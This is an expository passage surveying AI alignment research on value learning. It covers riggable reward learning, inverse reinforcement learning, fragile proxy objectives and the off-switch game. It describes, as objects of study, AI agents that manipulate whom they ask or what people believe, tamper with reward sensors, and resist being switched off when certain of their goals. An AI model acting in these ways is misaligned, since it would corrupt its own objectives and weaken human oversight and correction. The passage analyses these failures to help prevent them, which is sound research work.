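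*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalising the variance instead, because this most plausibly gives every theory or person "equal say". The variance is the average squared distance of a function's values from their mean. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post, also considers equalising the distance from the mean to the maximum, which is how much a candidate's value would rise if the agent took that candidate's best option instead of a random one.

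These methods can disagree. Suppose there are ten options. Function 1 gives utility 1 to a and four other options, and 0 to the rest, including b. Function 2 gives 1 to b and 0 to everything else. The probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4.

| What the method equalises | Function 1 divided by | Function 2 divided by | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
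| Maximum minus mean | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.44 |

Equalising the variance favours b because function 2 gives utility 1 to only one option in ten, so its variance is small and it is scaled up a lot. The result depends on how we count options. If we replace b with five versions of itself, such as doing b on each weekday, both functions give utility 1 to five options out of fourteen, so their variances are equal and a wins again. To equalise variance, a designer therefore has to decide how finely to divide the options, or how much weight to give each one.

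Equalising the range doesn't depend on how many versions of an option there are, but it does depend on the extremes. If we add to the two acts an act c, to which function 1 gives −1 and function 2 gives 0, the range of function 1 becomes 2. Equalising then shrinks the gap between a and b under function 1 from 1 to 0.5. Since 0.6 × 0.5 is less than 0.4, the agent switches from a to b, even though c is a bad option under both functions and the agent was never going to choose it.

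According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a cleverer method of rescaling can't avoid this kind of reversal. If a method respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one function determine every choice, it can't be independent of irrelevant alternatives. It can't be immune to lying either, which matters if the functions come from people who could exaggerate. The post also reports that a search for a principled way to rescale each function separately found no clear winner.

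It isn't obvious that a value learner should give its candidate utility functions equal influence. Equal influence is an attractive ideal for people because each has a claim to be heard, but the candidates are guesses about a target. On one guess a decision might be a matter of life and death, while on another it might hardly matter. If that difference is real, equalising the candidates erases it. But utility functions alone can't express the difference, so the designer has to get a common scale from somewhere else.

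### When the agent can choose what it learns

In the example of cakes and deaths, the agent was willing to ask because it thought both answers equally likely. Suppose instead that it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake and scores 1, while not asking still scores 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and causes three deaths. Although it can predict the answer, its evidence rule takes into account only an answer it has heard.

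Armstrong calls this motivated value selection, because the agent's present values influence which values it comes to have. It can also make an agent too eager to learn. If the agent could bake three cakes or cause only one death, hearing "cake" would raise its score from 1.5 to 3, and it would accept some loss to get that answer. With real people, it might choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or ask leading questions.

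A Bayesian agent can't do this with ordinary facts. Its present probability for a fact equals the average of its possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, whatever observation it is about to make. Armstrong proposes the same condition for candidate utility functions and calls it conservation of expected ethics. Under this condition, no action may change the expected probability that a candidate is correct.

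However, this condition isn't enough. Suppose that either cakes or deaths are easy to make and the other is hard, and the agent doesn't yet know which is which. It can make three of the easy one or one of the hard one. If it doesn't ask which is right to make, it will make three of the easy one, which has a one-half chance of being right, so its expected score is 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will say that the hard one is right, and it will make one of that, for a score of 1. It therefore prefers not to ask. Asking still doesn't change the expected probability of either utility function, because cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the hard one. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including the fact that cakes are easy.

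### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues turned these ideas into formal definitions. They call the candidates reward functions, but each one assigns a number to a complete history, so it is a utility function in the sense used here. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation after any actions the agent might have taken, and π is the agent's policy.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles the probabilities of the candidates. Formally, there must be some rule η that assigns a probability P(U|η, μ) to each candidate in each environment, such that

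P(U|h) = Σ P(U|η, μ) P(μ|h)

for every candidate U and every complete history h, where the sum runs over environments. The agent's actions can then affect what it finds out about the environment, but they can't affect what the right answer is.

A process is unriggable if the average function the agent expects to end up with,

Σₕ P(h|π) Σᵤ P(U|h) U,

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from every later point onwards. Otherwise the process is riggable. With two candidates, unriggable just means that no policy changes the expected probability of either one. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

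Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, and who adopts whichever career the first parent she asks recommends. The banker function is easier to satisfy and gives 10, while the doctor function gives 1. What kind of learning this is depends on what she believes about her parents:

| Her beliefs | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| Both will say "banker" or both will say "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable |
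| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | Riggable |

If her parents agree, she can ask either one to find out what they both think. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent has a one-half chance of saying "banker", so she can't favour a career by choosing whom to ask. But when her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", the environment doesn't determine which career is right. The probability of the banker function in that environment should be 1 according to her mother's answer and 0 according to her father's. If she knows what each would say, she is choosing her own values by choosing which parent to ask.

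Now suppose that asking her mother costs 1 under both functions.

| Action | Banker function | Doctor function | Function she adopts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask her father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

She asks her mother, although asking her father would have been better under both functions. The score compares a 9 from one function with a 1 from the other, a comparison that no candidate function defines.

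The arbitrary zero point of a utility function matters here too. If we add 10 to the doctor function, it still represents the same preferences, but asking her father now scores 11, so she asks him instead. In an unriggable process, adding a constant to one candidate adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it can't affect the choice. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never picks a policy that is certain to do worse than some other policy under every candidate. They also prove that for any riggable process, we can replace the candidates, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the agent picks such a policy.

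Unriggable learning has problems too. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its candidate functions reward a win for white or a win for black. Normally it gets the function that rewards its own side, but before the toss it can swap the functions so that it will want its opponent to win. Each function has probability one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. Armstrong's stricter condition rules this out because, given that the coin lands heads, the swap changes the probability that the agent should want white to win from 1 to 0.

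One theorem makes unriggable processes look safer than this. For any unriggable process, we can construct an uninfluenceable one that produces the same behaviour, usually with a larger set of environments, but the candidate functions may have to change. To reproduce the child's behaviour when all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the new process must set the target to 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function if both parents would answer "banker", and to half of each function if they disagree. Averaging these two targets gives the banker function, as it should after one parent says "banker", but nobody designing a process to give career advice would have chosen either target.

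### What the counterfactual remedy requires

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise whatever function is written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write one that is easy to maximise and put it in the envelope itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had we never switched it on, tampering achieves nothing, because what the agent writes is no evidence of what would have been there without it.

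In general, the designer picks a default policy. In each environment, a candidate gets the probability that the original learning process would have given it if the agent had followed the default. The agent may do something else, but it uses what it observes only to work out what the default would have led to.

They tested this in a small grid world. An agent starts one square from its father and two squares from its mother, with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and every step subtracts 0.1 under both. They trained an ordinary learner, which adopts the answer of the first parent it meets, and a counterfactual learner whose default was to walk to its mother. They then scored both learners by the function the mother would have named.

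| What the agent believes | What the ordinary learner does | Its score | Score of the counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Visits its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks its father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to its mother to hear an answer it already knows, because its evidence rule doesn't count the answer until she gives it. In the second case, it avoids both parents so that the banker function keeps a probability of one half. It calculates the value of doing this as 4.9, but the value under the correct function is −0.1.

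The counterfactual learner's advantage comes partly from the test's setup. The default policy made the mother's answer correct by definition. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct, and asking him would have been right in the third case. So the remedy protects a target from the agent's influence, but the designer still has to choose that target by choosing a default.

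The designer also has to give the agent a model of what would have happened under the default, and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance, precisely enough for a program to recognise them. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is an uncomfortable trade-off, since people would most want to modify the process when they had made a mistake in setting it up.

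Everitt and Hutter's remedy restricts the agent's actions. The agent predicts its reward in two ways, one based on its knowledge of how the world and its sensor work and the other on the probabilities of the candidates. It may only take actions after which the two predictions agree. In the chess example, the agent knows that the rigged sensor will report 1 with certainty, but under the candidates a reward of 1 has a probability of only 0.1 if it loses, so rigging the sensor isn't allowed. Among the remaining actions, losing is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8 and winning is worth 0.8. The agent therefore tries to win, without anyone having to list the ways it could tamper with its sensor. However, the two predictions must also agree whenever the sensor hasn't been rigged, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose initial probabilities that reliably achieve this.

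Another option, from Armstrong's 2015 paper, is an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. It maximises one function before a change and another afterwards, and gains nothing from causing or preventing the change. Such an agent wouldn't manipulate its programmers to get a particular answer, but it would have no reason to ask them anything unless they gave it one.

### Agents that rewrite themselves and people who change

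A value learner might also alter its own program, for example by replacing the evidence rule with one that favours candidates that are easy to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies when agents would want to do this. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result, self-modification is harmless if an agent judges possible futures by its current utility function, but dangerous if it judges each future by the function it would have by then.

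An agent that judges the future by its current values may or may not have reason to learn, depending on what "current" refers to. In the example of cakes and deaths, the agent held its present probabilities fixed, so it had no reason to ask. An agent that instead holds F fixed, including the evidence rule, can value new evidence. It still has no reason to replace the rule, because a replacement would lead it to worse histories, as measured by F. But holding F fixed doesn't stop the child from choosing which parent to ask, since that choice follows from F.

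Uninfluenceable learning assumes that the environment contains a fact about the target that the agent can't change. This assumption can fail if the target is what a person wants, because the agent may be able to change the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function vary over time and depend on what the AI does.

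In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. At first he rates seeing them at −100, but once he believes them he rates seeing more at 100. If the system adds up his ratings at each step, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over any period longer than two steps, the best way to maximise this total is to convert him and keep showing him the theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise long-term engagement implicitly have this objective.

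The system could instead judge everything by Bob's initial function. That function is already fixed when the system starts, so learning it can be uninfluenceable, meaning the system can't change its target by influencing Bob. But if Bob believes in conspiracies at the start, the system still has a reason to influence him by showing him conspiracies forever, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

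Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define the objective when preferences change. Each either rewards influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best policy. They doubt there is a definitive answer but are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count.

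## Inferring a person's utility function from choices

Dewey's value learner needs an evidence rule, and most proposals for one start from human behaviour. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to revealed preference in economics, which also infers what people want from what they do. A reward function gives a number to each step instead of a whole history, but adding up the rewards along a history, usually with a discount for later ones, gives a utility function on histories.

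The inference requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to her actions. The simplest model is that she always takes the best action. A more common one is that she is noisily rational, taking an action of value v with probability proportional to exp(βv). A higher β means she makes fewer mistakes. If tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee and β is 2, she chooses tea over coffee about 88% of the time.

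How accurate the inferred function has to be depends on its use. If an AI only has to imitate someone, any function that reproduces her behaviour will do. Ambitious value learning needs a function that captures what people care about, because the AI is supposed to maximise it and do better than they could. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data. The data could include what a person would do in any simulated environment if she were given fake memories of her life so far. A commenter objected that someone with a different life would have different values. Shah answered that anyone who believes this has a good reason to reject the idea of finding a person's true utility function. Even if a person's values are stable, unlimited data about her behaviour may not reveal them.

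### Tea or coffee

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns her rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. A value learner observes only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

Suppose Ann can have tea or coffee, and she takes tea. Here are three explanations:

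| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How Ann chooses | What an assistant should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and prefers tea | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward | Tea |
| She is perfectly mistaken and prefers coffee | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward | Coffee |
| She has no preference and a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards | Either |

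Watching Ann for longer doesn't settle what she prefers. If she takes coffee after dinner, she may prefer coffee at that hour, she may prefer tea and be mistaken again, or her habit may have an exception for dinner. Telling us she likes tea is also behaviour, and someone who gets everything backwards would say it while preferring coffee.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it could learn nothing more by watching. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. They see this result as a case of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

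An assistant that doesn't know the reward function can lose a lot of reward. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. Its worst mistake is to serve Ann a drink worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a loss of 2. If it always serves tea, it risks that loss. If it tosses a coin, it loses at most 1 on average, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. More generally, a theorem from earlier work on corrupted reward signals shows that an agent that knows nothing about the reward function can't guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

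### Preferring the simplest explanation

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists often choose among them by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function.

We can compute Ann's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, which adds very little to the program. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. All three explanations in the table are close to that minimum, because we can build each one from that description. For the first, we give reward 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. For the second, we put a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. For the third, we use the description itself as the planner and set every reward to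 zero.

An explanation most people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to record which of Ann's choices were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's values would have to specify how much of each price was bias. Their behaviour doesn't contain that information, and people from different cultures, or even the same person on different days, judge such questions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument only as a conjecture.

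Another part doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner in the explanation of Ann's behaviour that we think is right, the reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and is about as long as the original, however long that is. So even if simplicity ruled out the three explanations in the table, it wouldn't reliably distinguish what Ann values from the opposite.

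Explanations that are about equally long can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the right explanation could be the longer one. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and the results hold only for languages that can express operations like reversal briefly. Someone could design a language that expresses the right explanation in a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also find that measures of simplicity that count a program's running time fail in much the same way.

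### What stays open when we know how people choose

Even if we know how Ann's choices depend on her rewards, those choices may fit more than one reward function. This problem is known as partial identifiability. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to the reward function would leave all the data the same. They do this for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each.

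The best-known change is potential shaping. We give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero for final states. We then replace the reward for going from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later. The new function adds a reward for entering a state with high potential and takes it back when the person leaves.

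For example, Ann can drink coffee at home or walk to a café for tea. Suppose γ is 0.9, the café has potential 10, and her home has potential 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drink coffee at home | 4 | 4 |
| Walk to the café | −1 | 8 |
| Order tea at the café | 10 | 0 |
| Leave the café without ordering | 0 | −10 |

With the original rewards, walking to the café and ordering tea is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, compared with 4 for coffee at home. With the shaped rewards, it is worth 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8. At the café, ordering is better than leaving by 10 with both sets of rewards. Since the margins are the same, Ann would make the same mistakes equally often if she were noisily rational. But with the original rewards she puts up with the walk to get the tea, while with the shaped rewards she loves the walk and values the tea only because ordering it spares her from leaving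 without it.

An AI that planned Ann's morning with either function would send her to the café, so this ambiguity is harmless as long as her situation stays the same. Other kinds of data leave other changes open:

| Unlimited data of this kind | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisily rational person takes each action | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average |
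| Preferences between lotteries over complete histories | Potential shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, the unit of reward, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

The third row matches the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem because, apart from the unreachable steps, these changes amount to positive affine transformations of the utility of histories. It may be surprising that, in the last row, comparisons with mistakes tell us more than comparisons without them. As in the Thurstone model, how often someone makes a mistake shows how much more she values one option than the other, but only if her mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly.

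Moving reward between the possible results of an action can do harm when circumstances change. Suppose the café's tea is good half the time and bad the other half. Apart from shaping, Ann's choices determine only the tea's average reward, which is 10. Good tea might be worth 16 and bad tea 4, or the other way round. If the café improves and its tea is always good, the trip is worth −1 + 0.9 × 16 = 13.4 under the first function, but −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 under the second, which is less than coffee at home. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on the result of an action, a learned function can be almost arbitrary wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. Data from several environments reduce this ambiguity, but they don't help us decide whether Ann is rational or perfectly mistaken.

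Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. If the two functions for tea are the only possibilities, sending Ann to the improved café could lose at most 1.4, while keeping her at home could lose 9.4, so their method favours the café. Unlike Dewey's rule, it doesn't need a probability for each candidate. The worst-case loss also shows whether the data are good enough for the purpose. But the method assumes that the true function is among the candidates, and if the candidates include every reward function, as in the choice between tea and coffee, it can't do better than toss a coin.

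Most of these results assume that people discount each step by the same factor, but psychological evidence suggests that they discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym, with k = 1. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of people who discount in such ways isn't enough to identify the right policy for them.

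*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about potential shaping from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones. In that setting, the demonstrator's choices determine the rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for things the demonstrator has no chance of doing. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two conventions, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, for selecting a single function from those that fit. A convention makes the answer unique, but we learn nothing more about the person from it unless we have some other reason to believe the convention.

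### Mistaking means for ends

A learner with a slightly wrong model of a person's behaviour can infer a badly wrong utility function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, start with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case her AI assistant should cook them more often. Or she may prefer ice cream but care about her health, in which case the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

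A common method of reward learning fits a reward function to people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, on the assumption that people tend to choose the stretch with the higher total reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also add the value of each stretch's last state, meaning the reward they expect from then on. They prove that the method can then learn value instead of reward. If there are unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, and these comparisons link all the states, the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant.

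Their main example has three states, which we can put in everyday terms. Most of Alice's days are ordinary and worth 0. On any ordinary day, there is a 1% chance that concert tickets go on sale. She can then spend a day in the queue, which is worth −1, and go to the concert the next day, which is worth 20. After that, her ordinary days start again. She can also stay in the queue for as long as she likes. If she goes to the concert whenever she can, she gets 19 every 102 days on average, or about 0.19 a day. If she stays in the queue forever, she gets −1 a day, the lowest average any policy can give.

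| Kind of day | Reward | Value compared with an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Queue | −1 | 18.6 |
| Concert | 20 | 19.8 |

The queue has a high value because the concert comes next. A learner that treats these values as rewards will keep Alice in the queue, since it estimates the reward at 18.6 a day for staying and only about 0.38 a day for going to concerts. A much smaller error has the same effect. If the learner's only mistake is giving the queue a reward of 1 instead of −1, its estimates are 1 a day for staying and about 0.21 for going to concerts. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the learned reward contains any fixed share of value, however small, maximising it leads to the worst policy once the concert is good enough and rare enough.

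Rewarding someone for progress isn't always harmful. The shaping in the café example also rewarded progress, but Ann lost that reward when she moved on, so she couldn't gain anything by waiting there. In this example, the learner counts the reward again for every day in the queue.

The proofs of severe failure cover only this example. They also assume that the learned reward is an exact mixture of reward and value, or that Alice judges the value of each state correctly. Marklund and colleagues say their definition of such a mixture is probably too strict for real systems, but they still expect similar failures where the best states are hard to revisit and it is easy to stay in an unpleasant state that leads to them.

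### Maximising a function that is nearly right

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a test of similarity can exclude every function that would be disastrous to maximise. In their model, f gives the value people assign to each state of the world, and g is the function the AI optimises. As the AI's optimising power grows, it concentrates probability on the states where g is highest. They call g catastrophic if every such process pushes the expected value of f towards the minimum of f.

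First they consider a finite number of states, with values from 0 to 1, and a test that allows g to differ from f in some fraction of the states. If f isn't constant and no state has the perfect value of 1, a catastrophic function can pass the test as soon as the test allows a single error, because g can give the worst state a value of 1 and be right about everything else. In their example, an AI controls the switches where two trains approach a junction:

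| State | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the four states start out equally likely, and the AI multiplies each state's probability by exp(kg) and rescales the results to add up to one. The expected value to people is 0.5 when k is 0, 0.26 when k is 10, and 0.006 when k is 50.

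If people consider some states perfect and f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic function must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. A test can therefore allow as many errors as there are perfect states and still exclude every catastrophic function. This room for error disappears if the states form a continuous range and both functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. Suppose the test samples states from a probability density and requires that f and g rarely differ by more than a small amount. However strict the test is, a catastrophic function can pass by following f almost everywhere and rising to 1 in a narrow spike around the worst state.

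Another version assumes that training has taught the AI to care about everything people care about, though perhaps in different proportions. A restaurant's AI, for example, might care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. To serve as many meals as possible on a limited budget, it could buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely. A combination of the things people care about is efficient if none of them can improve without another getting worse. If the set of possible combinations is bounded, optimizing the AI's utility function can reduce human value to a given level or lower if and only if people value at least one efficient combination at that level or lower.

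These theorems prove that catastrophic functions exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues admit that their function with a spike isn't very natural. To estimate the risk, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each function. They suggest assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but the estimate would again depend on the choice of programming language. The theorems do show that high average accuracy is not enough to make a function safe to maximise. An error about one state in a million can matter a great deal when an AI looks for the state with the highest score, even though it would hardly matter if the AI picked states at random.

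### Assumptions, other evidence and narrower goals

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is impossible. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and they often agree in these judgments. So people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A designer could build some of them into a value learner. For instance, a value learner designed to assume that people usually get easy choices right can dismiss the idea that Ann is perfectly mistaken about tea.

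Researchers have built behavioural models that include hyperbolic discounting and risk aversion. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred rewards and that better models reduce them. The paper also mentions attempts to learn the model from data. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model will be completely free of error.

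Even if we can predict someone's behaviour perfectly, we may not be able to tell what they value. In the gym example, we can predict that the person will buy a membership and then not exercise, but we still have to decide whether her mistake was buying it or going home.

Evidence from inside a person's head might help us infer what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob's confidence suggests that his may be stronger. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and expect to lose. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Now suppose we can read the program she follows. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from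 Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want to charm Bob. This inference works only if we know that the number in the program is her estimate of her chance of winning. With a brain, we would have to find that out first.

A participant in the discussion of Shah's post suggested using some of a person's values to find the rest. The AI would first learn how she wants her life to go while she works out her values. For example, she might want a safe place to think, people to talk to, and help with philosophical problems. The AI would then infer her full utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah pointed out that this assumes people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. For instance, they might say they want to be free from manipulation when they would be better off letting the AI argue with them about their values. The participant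 agreed that he was almost certainly wrong about how he wanted his own life to go. Shah thought the function might still be close enough to lead to a great future, but given the results about nearly correct functions, that would depend on where its errors were and how strongly the AI maximised it.

A narrower goal requires less knowledge of what people value. If an AI only has to act as an expert would in familiar conditions, many of the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues describe make no difference. This assumes that the expert is good at the task and that the conditions won't change much.

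Another way to rely less on a learned function is to maximise it less strongly. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of its options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose an AI has 1,000 options and wrongly gives the highest score to a disastrous one. A maximiser will choose the disaster every time, while a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth will choose it 1% of the time. A 1% chance of disaster may still be far too high, and the method relies on disasters being rare among high-scoring options.

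## The off-switch game: what uncertainty about the function changes

A learned utility function may be wrong, so people will want to be able to switch off a machine that has one. A machine that is certain of its utility function usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can do little to increase its utility once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley proposed leaving the machine uncertain about its utility function, which would give it its own reason to let people switch it off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off.

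### Two players and one utility function

An assistance game has two players, a human and a machine, who share a utility function that only the human knows. Russell's group described such games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The machine is a value learner of Dewey's kind that learns about the function from the human's actions, which it treats as attempts to maximise it.

This machine acts while it is learning, unlike a program that only watches someone. It can ask a question or wait, and the human can choose actions that teach it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that a method called AssistanceZero has produced useful assistants in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

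### Act, switch off or defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision about one action. The machine can take the action at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer by telling the human what it plans to do and waiting for her to allow it or switch the machine off. She knows the action's utility to her, but the machine doesn't. If the machine ends up off, the utility is 0.

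Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, she allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −10, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine defers even though it thinks the action is probably good.

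*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game with a sample space in which each outcome determines the human's utility function. "The action is good for the human" is then an event. The machine can't observe this event, but by deferring to the human it can arrange to act only if the event occurs.

Uncertainty alone wouldn't make the machine defer. Suppose the action is worth 2 on average, and the human allows it 60% of the time at random, whatever it is worth to her. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the machine does better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which might also turn the machine off but carries no information about the action. A machine that can't learn anything more about its target behaves as if it were certain of the average of its candidate functions.

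The general result covers any beliefs about what the action is worth. Let G be the event that the action is good for the human and B the event that it is bad for her, and let U(G) and U(B) be the expected utility of acting given each event. If she always decides correctly, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

min{ P(G)U(G), −P(B)U(B) }.

The first term is what the machine would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. In the example they are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4, the difference between 6 and 2. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever G and B both have positive probability and the action's utility has a finite expectation. The machine therefore has a reason to defer even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

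The result assumes that the machine is already trying to maximise the human's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting a machine to do this a difficult open problem. According to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, the result also assumes that the game has only one round, that the human is rational, and that she can give feedback without losing utility. Small changes to any of these last three assumptions can produce a machine that resists correction.

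The proof is a version of I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that Good's theorem applies only to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their probabilities correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would have to approximate it. Some theories of choice also let an agent give extra weight to the worst results. Such an agent may refuse free information because it could be misled.

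### How often can the human be wrong?

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. This is also the probability that the machine would be wrong if it acted. As long as the possible gain and loss are equal, a machine that leans towards acting will defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself. If it is 95% sure that the action is good and the human errs one time in ten, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5.

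Sometimes this is what we would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. They think the car shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch, because a toddler could hardly tell what was wrong with the driving. They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The machine then has more reason to defer when it is less certain of the action's utility, and less reason when the expected utility is further from zero.

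A designer could try to exploit this by making the machine less confident than its evidence warrants. If the machine that should be 95% sure is only 60% sure, it will defer to the human who errs one time in ten, but people then get 8.5 on average instead of 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from.

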